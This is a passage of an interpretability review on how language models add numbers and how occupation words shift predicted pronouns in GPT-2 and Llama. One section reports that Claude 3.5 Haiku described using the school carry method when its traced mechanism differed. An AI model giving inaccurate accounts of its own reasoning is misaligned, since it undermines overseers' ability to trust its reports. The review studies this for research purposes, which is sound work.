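The list contains nine values, $a$ itself plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. With only one period, the points would form a helix, since $a$ moves steadily along a line while the cosine and sine go around a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-period version a helix. They fitted a matrix that turns the nine values into an approximation of the model's residual stream at the position of $a$.

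A good fit alone would not show that the model uses the helix, so a further experiment patched the fitted vector for $a$ into GPT-J's run on a prompt with a different first number and measured how much the logit of $a+b$ rose. At the best layer for each method, the real vector raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21, or 86% as much. The four circles without the linear part raised it by 6.83, the nine directions that capture the most variance by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. Patching in a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the logit, so the result doesn't simply come from having nine adjustable directions.

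The helix does less well on some other tasks. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector and 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that number representations may contain more structure than the helix captures. GPT-J also seems to represent numbers of 100 or more differently, so the results may not extend to three-digit operands.

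Their account of addition in GPT-J has four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits, with help from a few late heads that attend to the last position.

Patching supports the overall sequence. At some layers, the nine-value helix for $a+b$ reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than the 27 directions of greatest variance did. Kantamneni and Tegmark then kept only the most important 1% of neurons, which were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts they tested. Replacing the input to each of these neurons with a formula made from waves and linear terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs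 gave. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons depended mostly on the waves in $a$ and $b$, and in later layers mostly on those in $a+b$.

The third step is the weak point. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. Knowing these layers' inputs and outputs is not enough to identify the method, because the Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles and also produces the right sum. They call the method the Clock, but their evidence fits any method that turns two helices into a third. They also say that the Clock could be one of several methods the model combines.

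GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it reads answers off circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. In the worked example, the four periods also barely separate answers that are off by 10 from the right one. Failing to carry could also make answers 10 too low, but this should happen mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this pattern and attribute the errors to the conversion of the helix into logits.

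They also suggest that a model might use circles for ordinary addition because small errors matter much less on a circle with only ten widely spaced points than on a line. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very well ($R^2$ = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on this line gives fewer than 20% correct answers for sums below 100, while GPT-J gets over 80% right.

### Where the circles come from

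A circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, so a natural interpretation is that it is part of the decimal system. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) also models number representations as base-10 circles, although Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its causal evidence as limited.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that periodic structure can be misleading. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, including word vectors that predate transformers. Counts of how often each number appears in text have the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Yet these counts contain no usable information about last digits, since a number's frequency alone is not enough to determine whether it ends in 3 or 7.

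Fu and colleagues distinguish between having a peak and having groups of numbers that a linear probe can separate. A peak at period 10 shows that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on differ, but the groups can still overlap if the numbers within each one are widely scattered. They prove that the peak is necessary but not sufficient for a probe to succeed. In one comparison, a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, each had about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but probes for the last digit did no better than chance on it. On the transformer, the probes scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

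The probes' success depended on the text around the numbers. When Fu and colleagues moved number sequences into unrelated passages, the score for the last digit fell to 29. When they replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how common it was, the score fell to chance. The peaks remained after both changes. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 did little better than chance even with the original text, so a neuron that responds to multiples of 13 probably can't get that information from a circle in the embeddings.

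Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Nanda and Zhou, for inferring usable structure from peaks alone. This objection is fair for the evidence from prompted GPT-J and Phi-2, but it applies much less to the one-layer network or the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, where removing particular waves changed the answers as predicted.

Tokenisation affects whether a model trained from scratch only on addition learns periodic representations. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three. If the last groups of two numbers are 750 and 600, the last group of their sum is 350, with 1 carried. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations with nearly perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around,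 and the learned representations varied with the random seed and the training method. Probe scores in this case stayed near chance.

The number base also matters. Training on base-15 addition produced usable structure for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. Short sums of single-token numbers therefore do little to push GPT-J and Llama3-8B to develop circles, though these models could still learn them from ordinary text or longer numbers. A model that reads single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, needs further steps to combine them even if it represents each digit on a circle.

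### Are Fourier features only part of the mechanism?

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are important but argue that they are only one part of a more complex mechanism. They criticize Zhou and colleagues, partly for running causal tests on a model fine-tuned on addition. That objection doesn't apply to the later helix study, which used models without fine-tuning.

For GPT-J, the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's input follows a wave in $a+b$ with period 10, the neuron will be most active for sums with certain last digits, and the heuristic account would label it by those digits. The label only describes this pattern, but Kantamneni and Tegmark explain where it could come from.

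Range heuristics are harder to explain with circles. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, but the neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtraction results from 150 to 180 has only one active band. The model would need to combine the wave with information about size, or get the range from the approximate sizes of the operands without using a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in Llama3.1-8B, the helix works well at the position of the first operand, but the helix for $a+b$ has a weaker effect at the last position than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They suggest that the multiplication inside Llama's MLP layers may allow other methods to develop. They also note that the Llama3-8B neurons Nikankin and colleagues describe have patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J, and think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, which they did not investigate. The best evidence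 for a Clock-like method therefore comes from a different model (GPT-J) than the best evidence for a bag of heuristics (Llama3-8B).

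## Whether the parts amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorisation. Other researchers largely accept that the components are simple but argue that they are organised well enough to count as a procedure. In a procedure, each component has a definite job, such as finding the last digit, and the combined results give the right answer for every input in some range. A noisy procedure has the same structure, but one of its steps sometimes goes wrong.

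### Two paths to 36 + 59

The best-known example of such organisation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a replacement model with 30 million sparse features to draw an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The graph contains two main paths. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

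The second path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, 55 entries cover every pair of last digits. The first path needs no exact arithmetic. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate picks out the right one if it is off by less than 5. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 from 85. This method also needs no separate carrying step, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the ten that 6 + 9 produces. An estimate that missed by slightly more than 5 would make the answer wrong by exactly 10, which is also the most common error in GPT-J.

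When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also computed the graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, while training separately shaped the mechanism that does the adding. The reply is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the school method.

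The model's use of the same parts elsewhere is better evidence for a procedure. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic citations, just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. A component that works in both settings resembles a subroutine more than a rule tied to one kind of prompt. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9, but they also feed later features that help produce 27.

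Lindsey and colleagues call the two paths heuristics, though together they also fit the description of an algorithm. Neither path can find 95 alone, but combining them this way would work for any two-digit sum if the size estimate were good enough. The researchers present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim that the mechanisms are typical. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanism.

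### Separate neurons for ones, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that Llama3-8B works digit by digit, with a different group of MLP neurons for each position. Their main evidence is the swap that changed 578 to 573 by replacing only the activations of the ones group.

The groups are distinct but not fully independent. Swapping the ones group in additions lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points on average. The probability of the intended answer rose by 31 points, but that of an answer that also took its tens digit from the other sum rose by 11. In OLMo 2 7B, between 44% and 54% of additions changed to exactly the intended answer, depending on the digit, compared with only 15% to 33.5% in Llama3-70B.

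Digit groups alone cannot add 347 and 415, because 7 + 5 is 12 and the extra ten has to reach the tens digit. To find where the model handles this carry, Baeumel and colleagues copied the ones group's activations from 347 + 415 into the run for 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the group also passed on the extra ten, or 572 if it only set the last digit. The probability of 572 rose far more. A similar swap of the tens group favoured 528 over 628. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries, but they did not identify those mechanisms.

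Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that heuristic neurons belong to these digit groups. In the ones group, neuron 136 of layer 19 responds to even results, and in the hundreds group, neuron 2705 of layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999. The second neuron looks like a range heuristic but may only detect a hundreds digit of 9. This explanation works less well for the neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180, since that range depends on both the hundreds and the tens digit. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and it covers only the neurons that best distinguish the digits.

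The digit groups are therefore consistent with a procedure made of heuristic parts, at least for addition and subtraction, the only operations tested. The carry is the missing part, and many of the errors occur there.

### One-digit lookahead

A model that writes its answer one digit at a time has to choose the first digit before it has produced the others. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 sends a ten to the middle column, which raises that column from 9 to 10 and sends a hundred to the first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to $t$, and the largest carry that could reach that column is $c_{\max}$, the rule considers two possible carries:

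$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the two values differ, the rule picks one at random. With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1. For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so both values are 1 and the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the values are 0 and 1, and the rule gives 3 or 4 with equal probability.

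Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which read and write numbers one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums. The models did well on the three sets where the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry, and struggled on the two where that column's digits add up to 9. One of these two sets contained sums such as 256 + 142, which involve no carry, so carrying alone cannot explain the failures.

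Two other results support the same conclusion. While these models were producing the first digit, linear probes identified the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B had a large hundreds group at this stage, a tens group that shrank sharply after layer 31, and no ones group.

Gemma is more accurate than the proposed rule predicts, which suggests that it makes some use of the last column, as do the probe scores above chance. The rule leaves the carry uncertain only when two digits add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs do, so with random digits the rule should be right 95% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% (18.5/19) for the first digit, which is closer to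 three of these four scores, but their calculation treats the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common.

Adding more numbers makes a single column less informative about the carry. With four numbers, the largest carry is 3, and the next column leaves the carry uncertain for 30% of random digits. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the number of operands rose. These errors fit both a heuristic and an algorithm, because looking one column ahead is a heuristic, but it happens at a specific step of a digit-by-digit procedure.

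### Noise in the carry

A model may instead combine information from all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this possibility in Qwen3-4B, another model that writes single digits, using 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. They define the "carry potential" at a position as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

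where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

In their noisy quantisation model, the network estimates $\Phi$ with a small random error $\epsilon$ and then rounds down:

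$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Errors should therefore cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and almost disappear halfway between whole numbers, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found. Their best fit had a noise level $\sigma$ of about 0.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.80, although it counted only off-by-one digit errors and left out values of $\Phi$ with few examples.

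This rule and one-digit lookahead predict different error rates for sums whose next column adds up to 9. For 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 1.02, and noise of 0.05 would produce the wrong carry about 34% of the time. For 251 + 142, $\Phi$ is 0.93, and the same noise would produce the wrong carry only 8% of the time. One-digit lookahead predicts a 50% error rate in both cases. Testing both rules on the same model would show which fits better.

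Wen and colleagues also trained one probe to read the current column's digit sum from the final layer and another to read the carry potential. Calculating each digit from the two readings gave 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the carry-potential reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the digit-sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is therefore less reliable than the digit sum, at least as far as the probes can read it.

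In another test, Wen and colleagues shifted the final-layer vector along a direction that separates two carry values. Wrong answers near a threshold changed after smaller shifts than secure right answers did. This is limited evidence about how the model computes the digits, because any two nearly tied digits should be easy to switch by the final layer, whatever computed them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

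The results best fit a noisy procedure, since the rule would be exact without the noise, but they don't rule out a bag of heuristics. If the range detectors had blurred edges, two neighbouring carries could get similar support near a threshold, and the errors would cluster there too.

Larger models make related errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They counted two kinds of error. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment, the answer begins like the sum would if one number were shifted a few places. Together, these account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

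Close carry errors were largely independent. If each close carry goes wrong with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2%, a sum with 15 close carries would be correct 74% of the time. Misalignments are harder to explain by heuristics about the size of the true sum, because such heuristics should not favour an answer of the wrong size. They look like column addition applied to the wrong columns. However, some of these models can reason at length before they answer, so the errors may not come from single-pass arithmetic.

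### Multiplication errors that preserve parity

Carry noise explains multiplication errors less well than addition errors. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy quantisation model predicted the error rates worse than a constant average would have ($R^2$ = −1.74). Carries are also much larger in multiplication. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 162, receives a carry of 8 and passes on 17, while the carry in a three-number addition never exceeds 2.

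When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Chance would be about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. A carry that is off by one would change an even digit to an odd one, or an odd digit to an even one. The model's wrong answers also differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average.

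A bag of heuristics should produce wrong answers with roughly the right size and the right parity. A noisy procedure that represents numbers on circles would also produce such errors if its period-2 component were more reliable than the others. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to accumulated carry noise, but a slightly wrong estimate of the size would also change a leading digit by one. The multiplication errors therefore fit both accounts but somewhat favour heuristics.

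The pattern may not be general. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker preference for the correct parity (69.5% and 67.9%), and Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B showed none. But Llama and Gemma solved only 25.0% and 28.8% of the problems, so their errors may be too close to guessing to reveal much. Bolton and colleagues studied only outputs and left the search for the responsible components to future work.

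### What follows from the choice of word

The case for calling the mechanism a bag of heuristics is strongest for models such as Llama3-8B, which read 226 as one token. Llama3-8B's important neurons respond to simple patterns, and it can often still answer after losing every neuron of one type. It also makes mistakes on small problems that a robust algorithm would always get right. Nikankin and colleagues tentatively explain these mistakes by weak support for the correct answer, without assuming that any particular step failed. They note that studying models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. Much of the evidence for a noisy carry comes from such models, so differences in tokenisation may explain part of the disagreement.

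The LessWrong post *The Heuristics Hypothesis* extends the idea to all neural network computation. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data and proposes that later layers use the outputs of heuristics in earlier ones. On this view, a network generalises by combining heuristics in ways it did not encounter in training, and even search or planning could be made of heuristics. The post acknowledges that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of heuristics could describe anything. It calls the claim that people could understand the individual heuristics more testable. It also says that the evidence is biased because researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures.

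The main reply is that a fixed set of parallel detectors can implement a procedure. The adder in a computer chip consists of simple gates, many working at the same time and each responding to one pattern in its inputs, and it correctly adds every pair of numbers up to a certain length. Similarly, 55 last-digit features and a size estimate that was never off by 5 or more would solve all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This would probably also count as following a rule by Hu and colleagues' definition, since a training set could easily cover 55 facts.

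The dispute therefore depends less on whether the parts are simple than on whether each part's output has a fixed role in producing the answer. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* allows for fixed roles because its heuristics build on one another, so its bag of heuristics could contain an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the bag is unordered, and evidence of fixed roles would count against it. The digit swaps and the reused last-digit feature provide some such evidence for addition, but there is much less for multiplication and division.

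The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about longer numbers. A digit-by-digit procedure should extend to them with a similar error rate per column, so total accuracy should fall gradually with length. A model that relied on neurons for specific ranges of results, such as 150 to 180, would need new neurons for a twenty-digit sum. In long additions, close carry errors occur independently, which fits the first prediction.

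The two views also suggest different ways to improve a model. If one noisy step causes most errors, correcting that step should help. If the errors come from many overlapping rules, there is no single step to correct, and Nikankin and colleagues suspect that substantial progress may require changes to training and architecture. Wen and colleagues used their two probes to detect and replace inconsistent digits, which raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. This small gain is compatible with both views because the probes were unreliable.

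### Answers without written working

Except for the tests on commercial models, this evidence comes from models that write no intermediate steps. Even Qwen3-4B, which gets a new pass for every digit, does not write down the carries. A model that first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can read the 1 in later passes, so no single pass has to compute it in advance. The column method that Claude described would then actually be part of the computation, even if the model still used a lookup feature to find 6 + 9.

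Unreliable arithmetic in a single pass therefore does not tightly limit what a model can do over many passes. Bolton and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 post *On the Navier-Stokes millennium prize problem* for a language model's proof concerning a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. A model needs a very large number of passes to write a proof, and each pass can use the text produced by earlier ones. For large calculations, models often use external tools instead. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers much more accurately when it could run code, and that its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

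## How an occupation word changes the predicted pronoun

To predict a pronoun after "The nurse said that", a model only has to link "nurse" with a gender and raise the score of the matching pronoun, which is simpler than completing "226 - 68 =". The last word, "that", has no gender, so attention heads must carry the information there from "nurse". Researchers have traced parts of this process in GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The components they found seem to carry much the same gender signal, whereas the components for subtraction each carry a different piece of the answer.

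### Heads and embeddings in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2, from a compressed model to GPT-2 xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their Professions dataset combines 169 occupations with 17 templates to make 2,873 prompts. In each prompt, they replaced the occupation with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and measured the proportional change in the pronoun ratio. This change, called the total effect, was 92.6 in the nurse example and averaged 112 in GPT-2 small. It averaged 0.1 in a copy with random weights, so the model learned the preference in training. The effect tended to be larger for occupations that people had rated as more strongly gendered, with a moderate correlation (0.35 to 0.45).

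They also concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender. On the Professions prompts, this conclusion depends entirely on GPT-2 xl, which had an average total effect of 225, because GPT-2 large had the lowest average of the five models (97). A few extreme prompts can also dominate such averages. If the starting ratio for some occupation were 0.01 (an invented figure) instead of 0.14, the same swap would have a total effect of about 1,300, as much as 14 prompts like the nurse one combined.

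The trend is clearer on Winobias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and then a pronoun. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" makes "was screaming" more likely relative to "was caring". On average, swapping the pronoun in this way raised the ratio of the two probabilities by 12% in the compressed model, 25% in GPT-2 small and 105% in GPT-2 xl.

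Vig and colleagues used these sentences to measure the indirect effects of attention heads. They kept "she" in the sentence but gave one head the attention weights it would have had after "he". In GPT-2 small, doing this to ten heads had as much effect as doing it to all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. In the nurse example, one top head (layer 5, head 10) attended to the occupation stereotypically associated with the pronoun, while another (layer 4, head 6) attended to the other occupation. For the top heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, although this is not guaranteed in a nonlinear model.

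"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" swaps the values of individual neurons on the Professions prompts. By "neurons" it means single coordinates of the residual stream at the occupation's position, not MLP neurons. In GPT-2 small, swapping 4% of the coordinates had as much effect as swapping all of them, and most of that 4% came from the word embedding and the first layer. The test favours early layers, because a change at the start affects every later layer, while a change in layer 8 affects only the last few. The result therefore shows that swapping a small share of the coordinates is enough to change the pronoun, but not that the model stores the stereotype in the embedding.

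### Three searches of the same model

The Winobias heads help link a pronoun already in the text to an occupation. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) studied a different task, in which GPT-2 small chooses a pronoun after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". They used 5,083 prompts covering 299 occupations and compared three ways of finding the attention heads that matter for this task.

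The first method was causal mediation. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its output from the "man" or "woman" version of the prompt, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects. The second was an automatic circuit search, which removes connections in the model that have little effect on the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities. The third, their own method, uses gradient descent to choose about ten heads that, when replaced together, change the pronoun most while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

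Five of the top ten heads were the same in all three searches, whereas three random lists of ten from 144 heads would usually have none in common. Finding these five therefore depends little on the search method. However, all three searches used the same dataset and the same kind of replacement, so their agreement doesn't show that the heads would matter for other prompts.

Most of the heads were in the last four layers, far from the ones that Vig and colleagues had found. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference. But the interventions also differed, since the Winobias experiment changed only where a head attends, while the later one replaced everything the head writes. A late head that attends equally to "nurse" and "man" but copies different information from them would score zero on the first test and high on the second. The nurse prompt requires a head of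 this kind, and Chintam and colleagues suggest that their late heads do carry gender information from the occupation to the last position.

Both early studies examined models that are small by present standards, but newer models also link occupations with pronouns. Trinley and colleagues recorded the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten models when the context did not determine the pronoun. Nine gave "she" for "nurse" and eight gave "she" for "receptionist", while one model gave "he" for both words and for "secretary". The models disagreed more about "librarian", with six giving "she", three "he" and one "they". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that the pronouns 22 models produced for 40 occupations generally mirrored the gender balance in society. These results cover only outputs, so they do not show whether newer models use similar components.

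### Gender neurons in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou traced the signal to single neurons in Llama-7B. They first ranked the model's attention heads in two ways, using 2,000 sentences about professions, hobbies, colours and other everyday topics. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed directly to the prediction, and by how much zeroing each one narrowed the gap between the male and female versions of a sentence. Four heads were in the top 20 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Of these four, head 7 of layer 18 had the largest effect when zeroed.

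They then compared two prompts that call for a noun instead of a pronoun, "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". After the nurse prompt, the model ranks "woman" 15th and "man" 109th. After the guard prompt, it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th.

Yu and Ananiadou looked for neurons that ranked highly for both prompts. They also split each attention head into small units that work much like MLP neurons. Four of the neurons and units they found promote words of one gender and suppress words of the other:

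| Neuron or unit | Words it promotes | Activation, "nurse" | Activation, "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, head 7, unit 56 | himself, gentleman | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother | 1.09 | −0.03 |

Since a negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, all four components favour female words after "nurse" and male words after "guard".

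According to Yu and Ananiadou, the signal passes through them in order:

1. The occupation word activates gender neurons in the lower MLP layers, such as the ones in layers 11 and 14.
2. Attention units, especially unit 56 in head 7 of layer 18, carry the information to the last position.
3. There it activates later neurons, such as the one in layer 20, which add to the difference between "woman" and "man".

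To illustrate the last step, suppose that adding the layer 20 neuron's value vector once raises the logit of "woman" by 0.5 relative to "man" (an invented figure). After "nurse", the neuron's activation of 1.09 gives "woman" an advantage of about 0.55. After "guard", its activation of −0.03 gives "man" an advantage of only 0.015. The neuron is nearly off after "guard", so the preference for "man" must come from elsewhere. Only the attention unit responds about equally strongly to both occupations.

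The evidence for this chain is weaker than for the arithmetic chain in the same model. For "3+5=", Yu and Ananiadou zeroed a head and measured how far the later neurons' activations fell. For the gender neurons, they inferred the links from how well the neurons' weights align and from activations on two prompts. They also looked for neurons that matter in both prompts, which excludes neurons that respond only to "nurse" and makes shared neurons more likely to be found.

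Yu and Ananiadou partly make up for this with a larger comparison. They averaged each neuron's importance over 1,000 sentences and checked how often the top neurons were also among the 300 most important for a single sentence. The top ten were among those 300 in more than 60% of cases, even though 300 is less than 0.1% of all the neurons and attention units. The sentences ranged from professions to colours such as "pink", so a small set of neurons seems to matter for very different words. But this set includes two general neurons that also affect other tasks. The rate fell to about 30% as the set was widened beyond ten, which suggests that many of the other neurons matter only for certain words.

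### Swapping gender directions

If a few components carry a gender signal, reversing the signal in those components should reverse the predicted pronoun. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 small. Its prompts use names instead of occupations, such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model turns gender information into a pronoun than of how it associates an occupation with a gender.

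They split each head's output using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

Here $\nu$ is the weighted average of the vectors the head attends to. Each part $k$ has a fixed input direction $u_k$, a fixed output direction $v_k$ and a fixed strength $\sigma_k$. The product $\nu \cdot u_k$ is the only quantity that depends on the prompt, so it works like a neuron's activation. The logit lens shows which words $v_k$ promotes. Four of the directions they list are:

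| Direction | Words it promotes | Strength | Average activation, "he" prompts | Average activation, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, direction 1 | his, he | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 |
| Layer 10, head 9, direction 0 | her, she | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 |
| Layer 11, head 8, direction 6 | his, him | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 |
| Layer 11, head 7, direction 0 | herself, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 |

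The last one is by far the strongest and clearly promotes female words, but its activation is almost the same for both kinds of prompt. It adds about 16.7 times its output vector when the answer is "he" and 17.1 times when it is "she", so it hardly helps the model choose between them. The words a component promotes are therefore weak evidence of its role unless its activation also changes with the prompt.

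For the intervention, Ahmad and colleagues gave the gender directions the average activations they have on prompts of the other gender. They then multiplied the resulting change by a chosen factor and added it to the residual stream after the last layer. The table shows how often the model's original pronoun changed to the other one:

| Factor | "He" became "she" | "She" became "he" |
|---|---|---|
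| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues say this flips the pronouns "with perfect accuracy", but it does so only with amplification. They also highlight results at an amplification factor of 20, where the correct pronoun's average lead of 2.5 to 2.8 logits becomes a deficit of more than 40. Adding enough of a vector that promotes "she" will eventually make any model answer "she", so we learn little from the amplified results about what normally decides the pronoun.

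The unamplified swap is the fairer test, and it shows that these directions account for most of the preference when the answer is "he". When the answer is "she", the swap reduces the average lead of "she" from 2.84 to 1.01 logits but rarely reverses it, so other components must also support "she". Swapping only the directions that promote male words, without amplification, changes "he" to "she" in just 8.9% of cases, so the preference for "he" depends on several directions together.

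### One gender signal or many rules?

In the bag of heuristics for subtraction, components narrow the answer in different ways, so a range neuron cannot replace a last-digit neuron. The gender neurons in Llama-7B look more interchangeable because they push the prediction along a single scale from female to male. Losing one should weaken the pronoun preference without removing a separate piece of information. Their effects add up as in a bag of heuristics, but the neurons lack the variety that the term implies, so it would be more accurate to say that many neurons implement one heuristic.

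A model cannot infer from a general rule that people associate "nurse" and "pink" with women, so it has to learn each association from text. The first stage therefore probably resembles a long list of separate word rules, whose outputs later components combine into one signal. The best evidence for this shared signal is attention unit 56, whose activation is almost equally large for "nurse" and "guard" but has opposite signs.

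A single gender scale can't account for every result, though. Vig and colleagues also replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The coordinates with the largest effects were no longer concentrated at the start of the model. In GPT-2 small, only about 30 of the top 100 came from the embedding and the first layer. Ahmad and colleagues found separate directions for "they" and "their". *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) places first names on an approximate gender direction in several models' representations and finds that their positions correlate only to a limited extent with the models' biased predictions about occupations.

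The usual experiment also mixes stereotypical and factual gender. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a female stereotype and adds a word that is male by definition, so the components the experiment identifies could carry either kind of gender information. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, still uses this contrast as a benchmark. Yu and Ananiadou avoided the problem by comparing "nurse" with "guard", since both words are gendered only by stereotype.

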